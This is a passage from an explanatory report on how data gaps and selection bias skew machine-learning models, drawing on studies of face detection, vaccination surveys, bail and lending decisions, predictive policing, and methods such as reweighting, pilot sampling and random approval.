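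- In a task that asked whether skin lesions were malignant, images of younger patients did almost nothing for patients aged 55 and over. Their own images helped slowly, and halving the error takes about 32 times as many.
- In a task that predicted the ratings of book reviews, the size of the whole data set mattered more than the number of reviews in either genre.

These figures are rough. Rolf and colleagues warn that quite different parameters can fit the same data about equally well, and advise against treating the estimates as exact or as instructions. The broad pattern is more reliable than the numbers. Overall performance often changed little across a wide range of mixtures, while performance on each group changed considerably. In the photograph task, however, overall error rose sharply once animals made up less than 10% of the training set, and in the skin task once older patients fell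 below 20%.

### Faces

The best-known evidence about data gaps comes from software that analyses faces. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, found that commercial products that classify people's gender from photographs made more errors on women and on people with darker skin. Rolf and colleagues recount that companies responded by collecting more data on these groups. A follow-up audit by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini in 2019 found lower error rates for those groups, and often better accuracy overall.

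This sequence is what one would expect if a data gap had caused the disparity, but it isn't a controlled experiment. The companies could have changed their models at the same time as their data, and an audit of finished products cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test on a different task, face detection, which means locating the faces in a picture. One annotator labelled 16,256 images by the perceived ethnicity and sex of the people in them. White people made up 71%, and Asian, Black and Indian people roughly a tenth each. The team then trained versions of a detector that each left out one group: Asian, Black or Indian faces. They trained every version on the same number of images and tested them all on the same set, chosen to be equally difficult for each group.

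Leaving Asian or Indian faces out of the training data did not make the detector worse at finding them. It found 92.0% of Asian faces when it had trained on none, slightly more than when one of the other groups was missing. Only Black faces were detected less often when they were the group left out. The detector found 83.5% of them when it had trained on none, compared with 85.7% when Asian faces were missing and 86.5% when Indian faces were missing.

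Black faces were also the hardest to detect when they were in the training data. Their absence accounts for two or three percentage points of the gap, but several points remain even when they are included. Rarity alone can't explain the rest, because Asian and Indian faces were about equally rare and the detector found more than 90% of them. Moussi and colleagues suspect the cause lies in the learning process but do not identify it. Their results are averages of only three training runs, and one person sorted the faces into groups by perceived ethnicity.

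The same experiment shows why a smaller gap is not always an improvement. When the training data included everyone, the detector found 76.0% of women and 73.0% of men. Without women in the training data, it found 74.5% of women and 73.1% of men. The gap roughly halved because the detector became worse at finding women and barely improved at finding men.

### When a group's share makes no difference

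If a model can serve a group without any examples of it, as the results for Asian and Indian faces suggest, balanced data may matter less than people assume. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* on four data sets: chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions, online comments that might be toxic, and handwritten digits that the researchers had coloured red or green.

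For each data set, the researchers first trained a model on a random selection of the data. They then continued training its final layer on 11 versions of a further data set, all the same size, in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They repeated this for many ways of dividing the data into two groups, such as by sex, age or type of image.

For some groups, accuracy did not depend on their share of the training data. The X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether the further training used only older patients or none. By contrast, the skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the training data included no images from that source. This group is defined by where the images came from, not by a demographic characteristic.

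Alloula and colleagues then tested three common beliefs about which groups benefit from a larger share of the training data: those that were rare in the original data, those on which the model performed badly, and those with a very uneven mix of outcomes. None of these traits consistently predicted which groups benefited. Patients with medical support devices, for example, made up less than a fifth of the original X-ray data, but the model did no better on them when their share increased.

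Their own explanation is based on how the model represents its inputs. Before it gives an answer, a neural network (the kind of model used here) turns each image or text into a list of numbers, which works like a position on a map. The final layer draws a boundary across the map between, say, healthy and diseased lungs. If sick men and sick women occupy the same region, and healthy men and healthy women share another, a boundary drawn using only men will also work for women. If women's images lie elsewhere on the map, the model needs examples of women to place the boundary correctly.

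In the coloured-digit example, the model had to say whether a digit was odd or even. Colour is irrelevant to the answer, and red and green digits overlapped on the map. The model worked equally well on red digits when its further training included none. But the answer does depend on which digit is shown, so low and high digits were further apart on the map, about twice as far as the two colours. Accuracy on either group dropped sharply when that group was scarce.

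Alloula and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a group's share can matter. Let ε measure how far apart two groups with the same true answer are on the map, from 0 if they overlap completely to 1 if they are entirely separate. For two models that share the map and differ only in the final layer:

change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

For example, if ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy changes by one percentage point, no choice of shares can change either group's accuracy by more than five points. The proof shows that a group's share has little effect on its accuracy when the groups overlap, but not that it has a large effect when they are separate. The evidence for the latter is a correlation across the real data sets and a small experiment in which moving the groups closer together reduced the effect of their shares.

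The explanation also helped predict how balancing the data would affect two large radiology models, each trained on more than a million images. Both models separated types of image, such as different X-ray views, more than they separated ages, ethnic groups or sexes. Balancing the data used for further training by view or procedure raised average accuracy across the groups by two or three percentage points, while balancing it by gender or race had little effect.

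This is good evidence that equal shares are not always worth pursuing, but it does not show that a model can do without any data on a group. In the main experiments, the first round of training used a random selection of the data, so the model had already encountered a group whose share was 0% in the second round. When Alloula and colleagues trained models from scratch, the effects of a group's share were up to ten times as strong, although they still followed the separation between groups. The categories were also coarse. A model whose performance does not depend on the balance between white and non-white patients may still need examples of a particular non-white ethnic group. Alloula and colleagues warn that someone could misuse their findings to justify not investing in data on marginalised groups.

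A model's accuracy for a group can be insensitive to the group's share of the data and still be low. Some of the groups on which the models performed worst hardly improved as their share rose. When a group overlaps with others on the map, its own examples add little to what the model can learn from other people's. This is fine if the model is already accurate for the group, but if it isn't, raising the group's share will do little to help. A bank could raise the share of applicants with thin credit files in its data from 5% to 50% and still be unable to tell which of them would repay.

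## Samples skewed by how people enter them

Data can mislead a model about a group even when the group fills half of the data set and its records are detailed and correctly labeled. This happens when the members in the data differ from those missing from it. Selection bias is the distortion that arises when the chance of entering the data depends on the characteristics or outcomes under study. A data gap makes a model's predictions about a group uncertain, but selection bias can produce wrong predictions with high confidence, because the model has plenty of examples from an unrepresentative part of the group.

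The way people come to be included in a dataset can distort it, and *Bias in Data-driven AI Systems* (Ntoutsi, Fafalios and colleagues, 2020) lists several such distortions. In self-selection bias, some people volunteer and others don't. In reporting bias, witnesses report some kinds of event more readily than others. In detection bias, observers may notice the same thing more often in some people than in others, as when police find more offences where they patrol more.

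### A constant factor on the odds

Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, work out what selection does to a group's figures when the chance of entering the data depends only on a person's group and outcome. Their result uses odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. A 50% chance means odds of 1, and a 30% chance means odds of 3/7, or about 0.43. Within each group:

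odds in the data = δ × odds in the population

Here δ is the chance that a member with the outcome enters the data, divided by the chance that a member without it does. Selection keeps one fraction of the people with the outcome and another fraction of those without it, so it multiplies the ratio of the first group to the second by δ.

In the history with missing people, half of group B's 1,000 members were qualified. The employer's data included all the unqualified members but only 42.8% of the qualified ones, so δ in the formula is 0.428. The odds of being qualified fall from 1 in the whole group to 0.428 in the data, so the qualified share of the data is 0.428/1.428, or 30%.

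The same δ applies to any set of B's members with the same recorded features. Suppose that half of them have a strong work history and half a weak one:

| Members of B | Truly qualified | True odds | Odds in the data | Qualified in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong history | 80% | 4 | 1.71 | 63% |
| Weak history | 20% | 0.25 | 0.11 | 10% |
| All | 50% | 1 | 0.43 | 30% |

A model trained on this data still ranks B's members correctly, since multiplying by a constant does not change their order. The error appears when the employer compares them with group A. If A's data is complete and the employer interviews anyone whose chance of being qualified the model estimates at 70% or more, the employer will interview A's strong candidates and reject B's equally good ones.

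Favier and colleagues also prove that a skewed sample can mislead someone who tests a model for fairness. A perfect model would give B's members their true chances of being qualified, which are 80% for those with strong histories and 20% for those with weak ones. The data holds only 271 members with strong histories against 443 with weak ones, because more of those with strong histories were qualified and so stayed out. The model's average prediction for B on this data is therefore 43%. If half of A is qualified and A's data is complete, the perfect model appears to favour A by seven percentage points, and a developer who adjusted it to close that gap would make it worse.

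All this assumes that features have no further influence on who enters, which Favier and colleagues describe as a simplification. Selection may instead depend only on features. If people with strong histories stay out whether or not they are qualified, for example, the data contains too few of them, but the share qualified among those who do enter is correct. Real selection often mixes the two kinds of selection, and then no single factor describes it.

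### Why a larger sample does not help

Sample size appears nowhere in δ. Ten times as many people, recruited in the same way, will give the same wrong share with a smaller margin of error. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, expresses this as an identity that holds for any sample used to estimate an average, such as the share of people who are qualified:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

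The first factor, ρ, is the correlation across the whole population between entering the data and having the outcome. The second depends on f, the fraction of the population in the data. The last, σ, is the standard deviation of the outcome, which measures how much people vary. If everyone had the same outcome, a sample of one person would give the right answer. Meng's identity follows from algebra and assumes only that the recorded answers are true. For group B, ρ is −0.633, f is 0.714 and σ is 0.5, which gives an error of −0.20, the drop from 50% to 30%.

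In a random sample, ρ is zero on average, and its typical size is one divided by the square root of the population. For the roughly 230 million Americans eligible to vote in 2016, that is about 0.00007. Meng estimated from a large election survey that ρ was about −0.005 for whether people said they would vote for Donald Trump, some 75 times the typical size in a random sample. With such a correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, are about as accurate as answers from a random sample of 400. The effective sample size, meaning the size of a random sample with the same expected error, is roughly f/(1 − f) divided by ρ².

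Researchers can rarely calculate ρ, because they would need to know the true answer. COVID-19 vaccination in the United States was an exception, since the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared three online surveys with the CDC's count of adults who had received a first dose:

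| Survey | Typical number of responses | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 percentage points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 14 percentage points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 percentage points |

In April, the Facebook survey's effective sample size was below 10. The smallest survey's margins of error included the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves, but the Facebook survey's were too narrow to come near it. The CDC's count also has errors, so Bradley and colleagues repeated the analysis assuming it was off by 5% or 10%.

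The usual remedy is weighting, in which each answer from an under-represented group counts for more. The Facebook survey weighted its respondents by age and gender but not by education or race, and people without a college degree remained under-represented by nearly 20 percentage points. The missing weights can't fully explain the survey's error, because the Household Pulse did weight by education and race and its vaccination estimate was still off by more than ten points. Weighting makes the sample's mix of groups match the population's, but it doesn't correct the estimate if vaccinated people within a group are more willing to answer than unvaccinated ones. The Axios-Ipsos panel recruited by post and gave tablets to people without internet access. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one of its waves by age and gender alone, as the Facebook survey did, it overestimated vaccination by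 only 2 points, compared with 11 for Facebook. A small sample doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since two of three other small online surveys also missed the CDC's figure.

The Facebook survey's operators accepted that it overestimated vaccination but defended its usefulness. In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) point out that they designed it to detect local changes quickly, and that a constant error cancels out in comparisons between weeks or states. By early May, its ranking of the states agreed well with the CDC's. In their simulations, a random sample needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states as accurately as the survey did even on one of its worst dates, in March. Bradley and colleagues reply that the error was not constant. It grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so the survey exaggerated the speed of the vaccination campaign.

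Reinhart and Tibshirani are right that a sample can be useless for one purpose and good for another. But their defence holds only if the error is the same in everything being compared. When selection leads a model to treat two groups unfairly, the error in its training data usually differs between them.

The same pattern appeared in India in 2021, where the Facebook-based survey had an average error of 37% with about 25,000 responses, while one with about 2,700 had an average error of 14%, according to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*. In *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, Chooi (2026) examined a survey of 60,000 people for the 2024 American election. The organisers had matched respondents to the adult population on characteristics such as gender and race, but the survey still under-represented Trump voters. Its 4,035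 respondents in California estimated Trump's share of the vote only as accurately as a random sample of 13 would have, and its 88 in Wyoming only as accurately as a random sample of 17. Chooi reduced the typical error in a state from 13 percentage points to 5 by assuming that ρ would be the same as in 2016. This worked because ρ was similar in the two elections, which nobody could have known beforehand.

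### Outcomes that depend on an earlier decision

People decide whether to answer a survey, but in a court or a bank, an official's decision determines whether there is an outcome to record, which researchers call the problem of selective labels.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) traces the steps in an American bail case. A judge decides whether to set bail, and how much. A defendant who pays goes home, and the court records whether they return for trial. One who doesn't pay stays in jail and cannot miss the trial, so their record does not show what they would have done if free. Whether the data shows how a defendant behaves when free therefore depends on the judge's opinion and the defendant's money.

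Courts want to predict whether a defendant will return for trial. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on released defendants predicts this only for defendants whom a judge already expected to return. If courts never release people with a certain kind of record, the data will contain no outcomes for them, however many cases it includes. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder or for breaking a domestic violence protective order may be ineligible for release.

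Mitchell and colleagues describe two common ways to handle this problem. Developers can fit the model to released defendants and apply it to everyone else, though models often do badly on cases unlike their training data. Or they can trust the judges and assume that everyone in a category that courts never release would have offended. Mitchell and colleagues think such assumptions are unlikely to hold.

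Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, tested how much the choice matters on 90,732 cases from Pennsylvania. Only 0.01% of defendants refused bail failed to appear, typically after an escape or a death. The researchers treated these cases, and others in which detention had settled the outcome, in five ways:

| Treatment of detained defendants | What it assumes |
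|---|---|
| Keep the label "appeared" | All of them would have appeared if free |
| Change the label to "failed to appear" | None of them would have appeared |
| Leave them out | Courts in effect detained people at random |
| Leave them out, and give more weight to released defendants who resemble them | Everyone had some chance of release, and the data includes everything that influenced it |
| Copy the outcomes of the most similar released defendants | People with similar records behave similarly |

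Researchers trained three kinds of model under each assumption about what detained defendants would have done if released. The choice of assumption changed the predicted risks, sometimes by more than the choice of model did. Accuracy on released defendants could not show which assumption was right, because the assumptions were about the detained ones.

Lending works the same way, often with more of the outcomes missing. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses the public records of LendingClub, an American online lender. The company received 390,644 applications in 2012 that either ended in refusal or led to a loan with a known outcome. It made 53,367 of those loans, and 8,644 of them ended in default. Nobody knows whether the other 337,277 applicants would have repaid. From these records alone, the default rate among all applicants could be anywhere from 2%, if everyone refused would have repaid, to 89%,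 if none of them would have. The two sets of records are also not fully comparable, because a refused application shows the amount requested, while the lender may have reduced the amount shown on an approved loan.

Outcome data can be especially scarce for some kinds of applicant. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) reanalyses data from a German bank with 9,780 applicants. The bank accepted 63.4% of its existing customers but only 6.5% of new ones, so it had repayment outcomes for about 250 new customers and none for the other 3,600 or so. Weighting could in principle let accepted applicants represent similar ones who were refused. In this case, one accepted applicant would have had to count as 307 people, and the effective sample size would have fallen to about 340. Leaving out new customers would ease the problem, but they are the applicants the bank most needs to learn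 about.

Statisticians can also use a "shadow variable", a recorded characteristic that helps predict repayment but has no influence of its own on whether the bank accepts someone. With one, an analyst can sometimes work out how the missing outcomes differ from the known ones. Bücker proves that no such variable exists if the bank picks applicants by the best score its formula can produce, because any characteristic that would improve the score is already in it and so affects acceptance. The exception is a characteristic that helps predict repayment in a way the formula cannot express. None of the 13 characteristics in the German data was usable as a shadow variable.

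When Bücker looked only at applicants the bank had accepted, nine characteristics seemed to matter. He then assumed that, among existing customers with identical records, those who would repay were at most 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as those who wouldn't. After he allowed for that much selection and for chance, the direction of the effect remained certain for only one characteristic, the lowest class of credit rating.

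Selective labels can also make a group look better than it is. Suppose 600 of 1,000 applicants from a group would repay, and a prejudiced loan officer approves only 300 whom he finds exceptionally convincing. Of these, 270 repay. Someone in the group who would repay is six times as likely to get a loan as someone who wouldn't (45% against 7.5%), so δ is 6 and the recorded repayment rate is 90% instead of 60%. If the officer's impressions are not in the files, a model trained on these loans will overestimate how likely the group's next applicants are to repay. The bank may then lose money on them and conclude that it was right to be strict.

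Errors can also persist when a model makes decisions and then learns from the results. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small mathematical example in which a decision-maker accepts only cases that the model scores at zero or above. All the accepted cases turn out well, so retraining on them pushes the model's one weight to its maximum. The rejected cases, which might have corrected it, never enter the data.

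One group can fall further behind in this way. Tolan (2018), in *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making*, imagines a court that releases women more often than men. The court collects more outcomes for women, so its predictions become more accurate for women than for men, and men are harmed as the court keeps using the model. Lee and colleagues warn lenders against assuming that everyone they refused would have defaulted, since this does most harm to groups that lenders have long excluded. Unless a bank approves some applicants at random, it may never find out that it was wrong about the people it would have refused.

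### Patrols that follow the record

Police records create a similar loop, because officers can record only the offences that they or others notice. Suppose districts A and B have the same amount of crime, but police used to patrol A more, so the files show 60 offences in A and 40 in B. The force has 100 patrols to send out, and each has a 50% chance of finding an offence in either district.

If software divides the patrols in proportion to the files, 60 go to A and find 30 offences, while 40 go to B and find 20. The new records again put 60% of offences in A, so they appear to confirm the old ones. If the force instead sends every patrol to the district with the longer record, the files will contain 110 offences in A and 40 in B after one round, and 160 and 40 after two. A's share rises from 60% to 80% although the districts do not differ.

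In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a published crime-prediction algorithm on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, and compared the areas it flagged with estimates of drug use from a national health survey. Estimated drug use was spread across the city, but the algorithm repeatedly flagged the areas where police had already recorded the most drug crime. If police had followed its predictions, they would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in the two groups. When the researchers assumed that extra patrols would find extra crime, the algorithm predicted even more strongly that crime would occur in the areas it had flagged.

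*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Danielle Ensign and colleagues, 2018) shows mathematically that if one district has even slightly more crime than another, dividing patrols in proportion to the crime earlier patrols found will eventually send nearly all of them there. Patrols in that district find crime slightly more often, which attracts more patrols. Crimes reported by residents slow this process but don't stop it. As a correction, the paper proposes giving less weight to offences from districts the police were likely to visit anyway.

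Both studies show what such software would do under stated assumptions, but neither measured its effect on a police force that used it. Ntoutsi and colleagues cite the drug records as an example of a loop that starts with too many records of a group. Lending loops usually start with too few records. The label in the drug data is also faulty, because it counts offences that police find rather than offences that people commit.

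### Tips about benefit fraud

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax administration used a system to choose which recipients to check for fraud. The administration falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud and told them to repay the benefits. The system disproportionately affected people without Dutch nationality because its model rated them a higher risk.

Favier and colleagues suggest selection bias as a cause. They cite an analysis which found that a fraud database, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening, relied heavily on tips from citizens. They say the administration trained its model on this database. They therefore call it "plausible" that Dutch citizens reported foreigners more readily than one another for the same conduct. If fraud by foreigners was twice as likely to prompt a tip as fraud by Dutch people, and honest claimants in both groups were equally likely to end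 up in the database, the data would overstate foreigners' odds of fraud relative to Dutch people's by a factor of two.

The false accusations and unequal treatment are documented, but the claim that people over-reported foreigners is a hypothesis. A model that treated nationality as a warning sign could have produced the same disparity, whatever the tips contained. Checking a random sample of claimants would help settle the question, because it would measure how common fraud was in each group without relying on tips.

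### Who writes, what survives and who rates

The text that trains a language model is selected in several stages, beginning with who writes online. Suppose that 90% of patients are satisfied with a treatment, but dissatisfied patients are five times as likely to post about it. Only about 64% of the posts will be favourable, and collecting more posts will not change this. Ease of access skews the sample further. Ntoutsi and colleagues mention that researchers overstated Twitter's role in society because its data was easy to obtain.

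Quality filters then select among the pages. In the audit by Stranisci and colleagues, deleting everything that the blocklist of sexual vocabulary flagged would cut the ratio of transgender to cisgender mentions by more than half. The effect on the whole web would be smaller, since the audit covered only sentences that at least one filter had flagged. The filter also changes what the remaining text is about, because a frank discussion of sexual health is less likely to survive than a news report. A model could therefore be trained on a lot of text about transgender people that is still unrepresentative of what is written about them.

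The people who rate a model's answers are also a sample, and the volunteers behind OpenAssistant Conversations were mostly men. A developer could give the women's ratings more weight, as pollsters do. That would balance the sexes, but women who volunteer to rate a chatbot may still differ from women who don't. Weighting by education and race similarly failed to correct the Household Pulse Survey.

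How much these selections matter depends on what the model learns from the text. Meng's identity applies to averages, and a collection of posts that misrepresents patients' opinions may still teach a model grammar. Where the skew matters, it is harder to measure than in a survey. The CDC's count exposed the errors in the vaccination surveys, and election results exposed those in the polls. Developers have no comparable way to check what people who never post online would have written, or how people who never rate answers would have rated them.

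## Collecting data to fill gaps and correct skewed samples

If people are missing from a data set, developers can sometimes collect data on them. Chen and colleagues advise developers to first find out why a model makes errors for a group, because more examples reduce variance but not noise, which calls for new variables. To choose those variables, they suggest sorting people into clusters of similar cases and looking for the clusters where the model's error rates differ most between groups. A bank might find such a cluster among applicants with little credit history.

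New data also needs accurate labels. Rolf and colleagues warn that if annotators systematically misrepresent a group, choosing the best number of examples from that group only makes the model better at predicting the wrong labels. The engineer who gathered more files on women, labeled by the same biased raters, made this mistake.

Correctly labelled data can still make a model worse if it comes from an unsuitable source. Rolf and colleagues had 16,965 training images of skin lesions from several medical studies, and 7,401 of them came from one study in which every lesion was benign. They trained one model with that study and one without it, then tested both on lesions from the other studies. Leaving the study out raised the chance that the model would rank a malignant lesion above a benign one from 89.0% to 90.5%.

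### How many examples from each group?

Suppose a developer can afford 10,000 examples, and a minority makes up 10% of the target population. A proportional sample would have 1,000 members of the minority and 9,000 of the majority. Rolf and colleagues show that such a sample usually doesn't give the lowest average error across the population, even though the minority accounts for only a tenth of that average.

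In their scaling law, the part of a group's error that depends on its own examples is σ²·n_g⁻ᵖ, where n_g is the number of examples from the group. One more example lowers this error by roughly p·σ²/n_g^(p+1), and the improvement counts towards the population average in proportion to the group's population share, γ. If p is 1 and σ is the same for both groups, an extra minority example in the proportional sample lowers the average nine times as much as an extra majority example. The developer should therefore replace majority examples with minority ones until the two gains are equal, which happens when:

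best share for group g = (γ_g · σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)) / Σ (γ_h · σ_h²)^(1/(p+1))

The sum runs over all groups h. With p = 1 and equal constants, each group's share of the data is proportional to the square root of its share of the population. If a minority makes up 10% of the population and the majority 90%, the square roots of 0.1 and 0.9 are about 0.316 and 0.949, so the minority should supply 0.316/1.265, or 25%, of the data.

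| | Proportional sample | Lowest average error | Equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority examples | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| Majority examples | 9,000 | 7,500 | 5,000 |
| Change in minority's error term | – | −60% | −80% |
| Change in majority's error term | – | +20% | +80% |
| Change in population average | – | −20% | 0% |

A sample with equal numbers from each group gives the same average error across the population as the proportional sample, but distributes the errors differently, so a developer who cares about the gap between groups might prefer it. The percentages cover only the group-specific part of the error. Total error changes by less, because the other terms in the law depend on the size of the whole data set or don't depend on data at all.

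The 25% figure also depends on the constants. If σ is three times as large for the minority, its best share rises to 50%. If σ is equal for both groups but p is 0.5, the best share is about 19%. If σ is zero for both groups, every mixture is equally good. The formula also requires p to be the same for all groups, but p often differed between groups in the curves that Rolf and colleagues fitted to real data. They add that if the formula gives a share far above a group's share of the population, developers should ask why. The model or the recorded features may suit the majority better, and changing those may be preferable.

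### Learning the constants from a pilot sample

Developers don't know σ and p before they start. Rolf and colleagues tested whether a small pilot sample could be used to estimate them, using book reviews in two genres, history and fantasy. They drew 2,500 reviews from each genre, fitted the scaling law to them, and calculated the mixture that should minimise the error on whichever genre fared worse. They then drew a new training set with that mixture, trained a model to predict ratings, and repeated the procedure ten times. On average, error on the worse-off genre was lower than with a proportional or an equal split, and overall error was no higher.

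The recommended mixtures were unstable, however. For a new training set of 5,000 reviews, the share recommended for one genre ranged from 0.02% to 4% across the ten pilots. For 40,000 reviews, eight times the size of the pilot, it ranged from almost nothing to 82%. A developer runs only one pilot and cannot tell whether it is typical. Rolf and colleagues recommend treating the result as one signal among many, especially when the final data set will be much larger than the pilot. Alloula and colleagues also found such curves unstable, and some groups in their study gained nothing from a larger share. It seems safer to collect data in several rounds and check after each one whether the group's error is still falling.

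### Reweighting instead of collecting

Many developers have no say in how their data is collected and work with what *Representation Bias in Data* calls "found data". They can still reweight it for training, as pollsters reweight survey responses. The usual weight for each example is its group's share of the population divided by that group's share of the data.

Suppose a minority is 10% of the population but only 100 of 10,000 examples. To match the population, each minority example gets a weight of 10 and each majority example a weight of about 0.91. The weighted average error is then correct in expectation, but a tenth of it depends on 100 people, so a few unusual people among them can change it noticeably. The weighted sample is only as precise for estimating the population average as 5,500 examples drawn in the right proportions. With only ten minority examples out of 10,000, each gets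 a weight of 100, and the equivalent sample size falls to about 925.

Weights do even less for estimates about the minority itself. If 80% of its members repay their loans, a sample of 100 gives an estimate of that rate with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, however they are weighted. Collecting data on 1,000 would reduce the margin to 2.5 points.

Rolf and colleagues prove a general version of this. One ideal set of weights reflects how much errors vary within each group. For any other set, a different mixture of the same number of examples gives the same expected result with less variance. In their experiments, reweighting helped most when one group was almost absent and helped less as the mixture improved. It had little effect on predictions of income or of who would complete an online course, and it made the book-review model worse. For images, training the model to minimise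 the error of the worst-off group worked better than ordinary reweighting. Neither method helped as much as a well-chosen mixture, but both cost much less than collecting data, so they are reasonable to try first.

### Anchoring a skewed sample

Adding people to a skewed sample doesn't correct it if they are selected in the same way as the original sample. A small probability sample can correct it, because everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. The developer keeps the large data set for its detail and uses the small one to measure how skewed the large one is.

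In the earlier example of missing people, 30% of the employer's records on group B were of qualified people, although the true share was 50%. Suppose the employer draws 200 members of B at random, persuades them all to take part, and finds that 100 are qualified. The odds of being qualified are 0.43 in the records and 1 in the random sample, so the selection factor δ is 0.43. Dividing the model's odds by 0.43 corrects its predictions. For members with a strong work history, the estimated chance of being qualified rises from 63% to 80%, and the employer would now interview them.

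With only 200 people, the 50% figure has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the corrected estimate for strong candidates could be from 75% to 84%, which is still above the employer's cut-off of 70%. The correction assumes that δ is the same for strong and weak work histories. The employer can check this roughly by comparing the records with the random sample in each category.

The method fails if the random sample is also skewed, for example because qualified people are too busy to reply. So a developer's budget is better spent on repeated visits to a few hundred randomly chosen people than on thousands more volunteers, as the surveys of COVID-19 vaccination suggest.

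### Approving some cases at random

When an outcome depends on an earlier decision, drawing a random sample means making some decisions at random. Lenders have long tried to avoid this through reject inference, which *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, 2019) describes as assigning labels to rejected applicants. In self-learning, for example, a model trained on accepted applicants labels some of the rejected ones and then trains on them too. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) similarly measures fairness using real outcomes for accepted people and predicted outcomes for the rest. These methods can make better use of existing records, but the added labels are guesses. According to *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026), a 2004 study by Crook and Banasik found that the assumption behind reject inference in lending holds only under narrow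 conditions.

Suppose a bank turns down 1,000 loan applicants, then picks 100 of them at random and lends to them anyway. If 70 repay, the bank can estimate that about 70% of all the applicants it turned down would have repaid, with a margin of error of about 9 points. If each repaid loan earns $200 and each default costs $1,000, the bank loses $16,000 on the experiment, and it was right not to lend to these applicants as a whole. But if 38 of the 40 borrowers with steady jobs repaid, the bank has also found good borrowers that its model would have kept rejecting.

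*Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) proposes two ways to limit the cost of lending to people below the normal cut-off score. The lender sets a minimum score for these loans and limits how often it approves applicants between that minimum and the cut-off. A bank with a cut-off of 600 might approve one in ten applicants who score between 550 and 600. It would still learn nothing directly about people below 550, who may include most of a group that lenders have long excluded.

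Lenders have tried random approval. *Microcredit in Theory and Practice Using Randomized Credit Scoring for Impact Evaluation* describes a for-profit lender near Manila that used a scoring model to identify marginal applicants, who were neither clearly good nor clearly bad, and approved them with a preset probability. *Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2007) describes an experiment in which a South African lender approved a random selection of applicants it had narrowly turned down. Compared with similar applicants who did not get credit, the borrowers were more likely to have work and less likely to be hungry or poor. The loans appear to have been profitable, although J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials of social policy, notes that they made substantially less money than the lender's usual ones. Both experiments were designed to measure how credit affects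 borrowers. They show that random approval is feasible and need not lose money, but they do not show that it makes a scoring model fairer.

The ethics of random choice depend on who bears the risk. The South African lender worked in a market where interest rates were around 200% a year, and a borrower who defaulted could end up worse off than someone who was refused. J-PAL reports that men who were offered loans felt more stress, though they had fewer symptoms of depression. If a bank concentrates its random approvals on a group it knows little about, that group also bears most of the defaults. When a court releases a defendant at random, other people may be harmed without having agreed to the risk. Random choice is easiest to defend for marginal cases, where the decision-maker doesn't know which decision is right and a mistake does limited damage.

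Selective labels are also a problem when testing an exploring algorithm on old records. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) compares a résumé-screening algorithm of this kind with a firm's existing practice, but has no results for candidates the firm never interviewed.

A less risky option is to follow up people who were turned away. Whether this can work depends on the kind of label. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* distinguishes between labels that exist for everyone but are hidden from the decision-maker and labels that exist only for people who were accepted. An untested patient either has the disease or doesn't, so a later test can supply the label. An applicant who never got a loan has no repayment to record. The bank could check whether they repaid another lender, but the terms may have been different, and applicants whom every lender refused would still be missing. *Post-Rejection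 Follow-up Sampling* studies automated trading in crypto tokens, where follow-up is easy because a token's price keeps moving whether or not the system buys it. The paper notes that lending, bail and hiring lack this advantage.

### Photographs with consent

Most image data sets come from the web, and the people in them seldom agreed to take part. Sony AI, a research company within the Sony group, tried to show that it could build a diverse data set without such images. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes the result, FHIBE, which contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Images from Africa make up 44.7% of the total. Participants described their own ancestry, pronouns and appearance, and they can withdraw their images at any time and keep their pay. The median payment to the people photographed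 was 12 times the local minimum wage.

The team bought 28,703 images from three suppliers for nearly $308,500 and spent about $450,000 more on quality checks, legal services and a data platform. That is roughly $74 per image in the final set, not counting the time of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on it. The team discarded 5,855 images because of problems with consent or copyright forms, and another 3,848 because they suspected that the person who submitted the image was not the person in it.

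Xiang and colleagues suspect that, despite good intentions, they encouraged some of this fraud. Suppliers paid more for people who were hard to find, such as older people, which gave others a reason to pretend to belong to those groups. The discarded images were more likely to show older people, people with lighter skin, and people of European, American or Oceanian ancestry, so removing them reduced those groups' share of the data. Participants also had to pass a short English test to ensure that they could understand the consent form, which excluded many people who don't know English.

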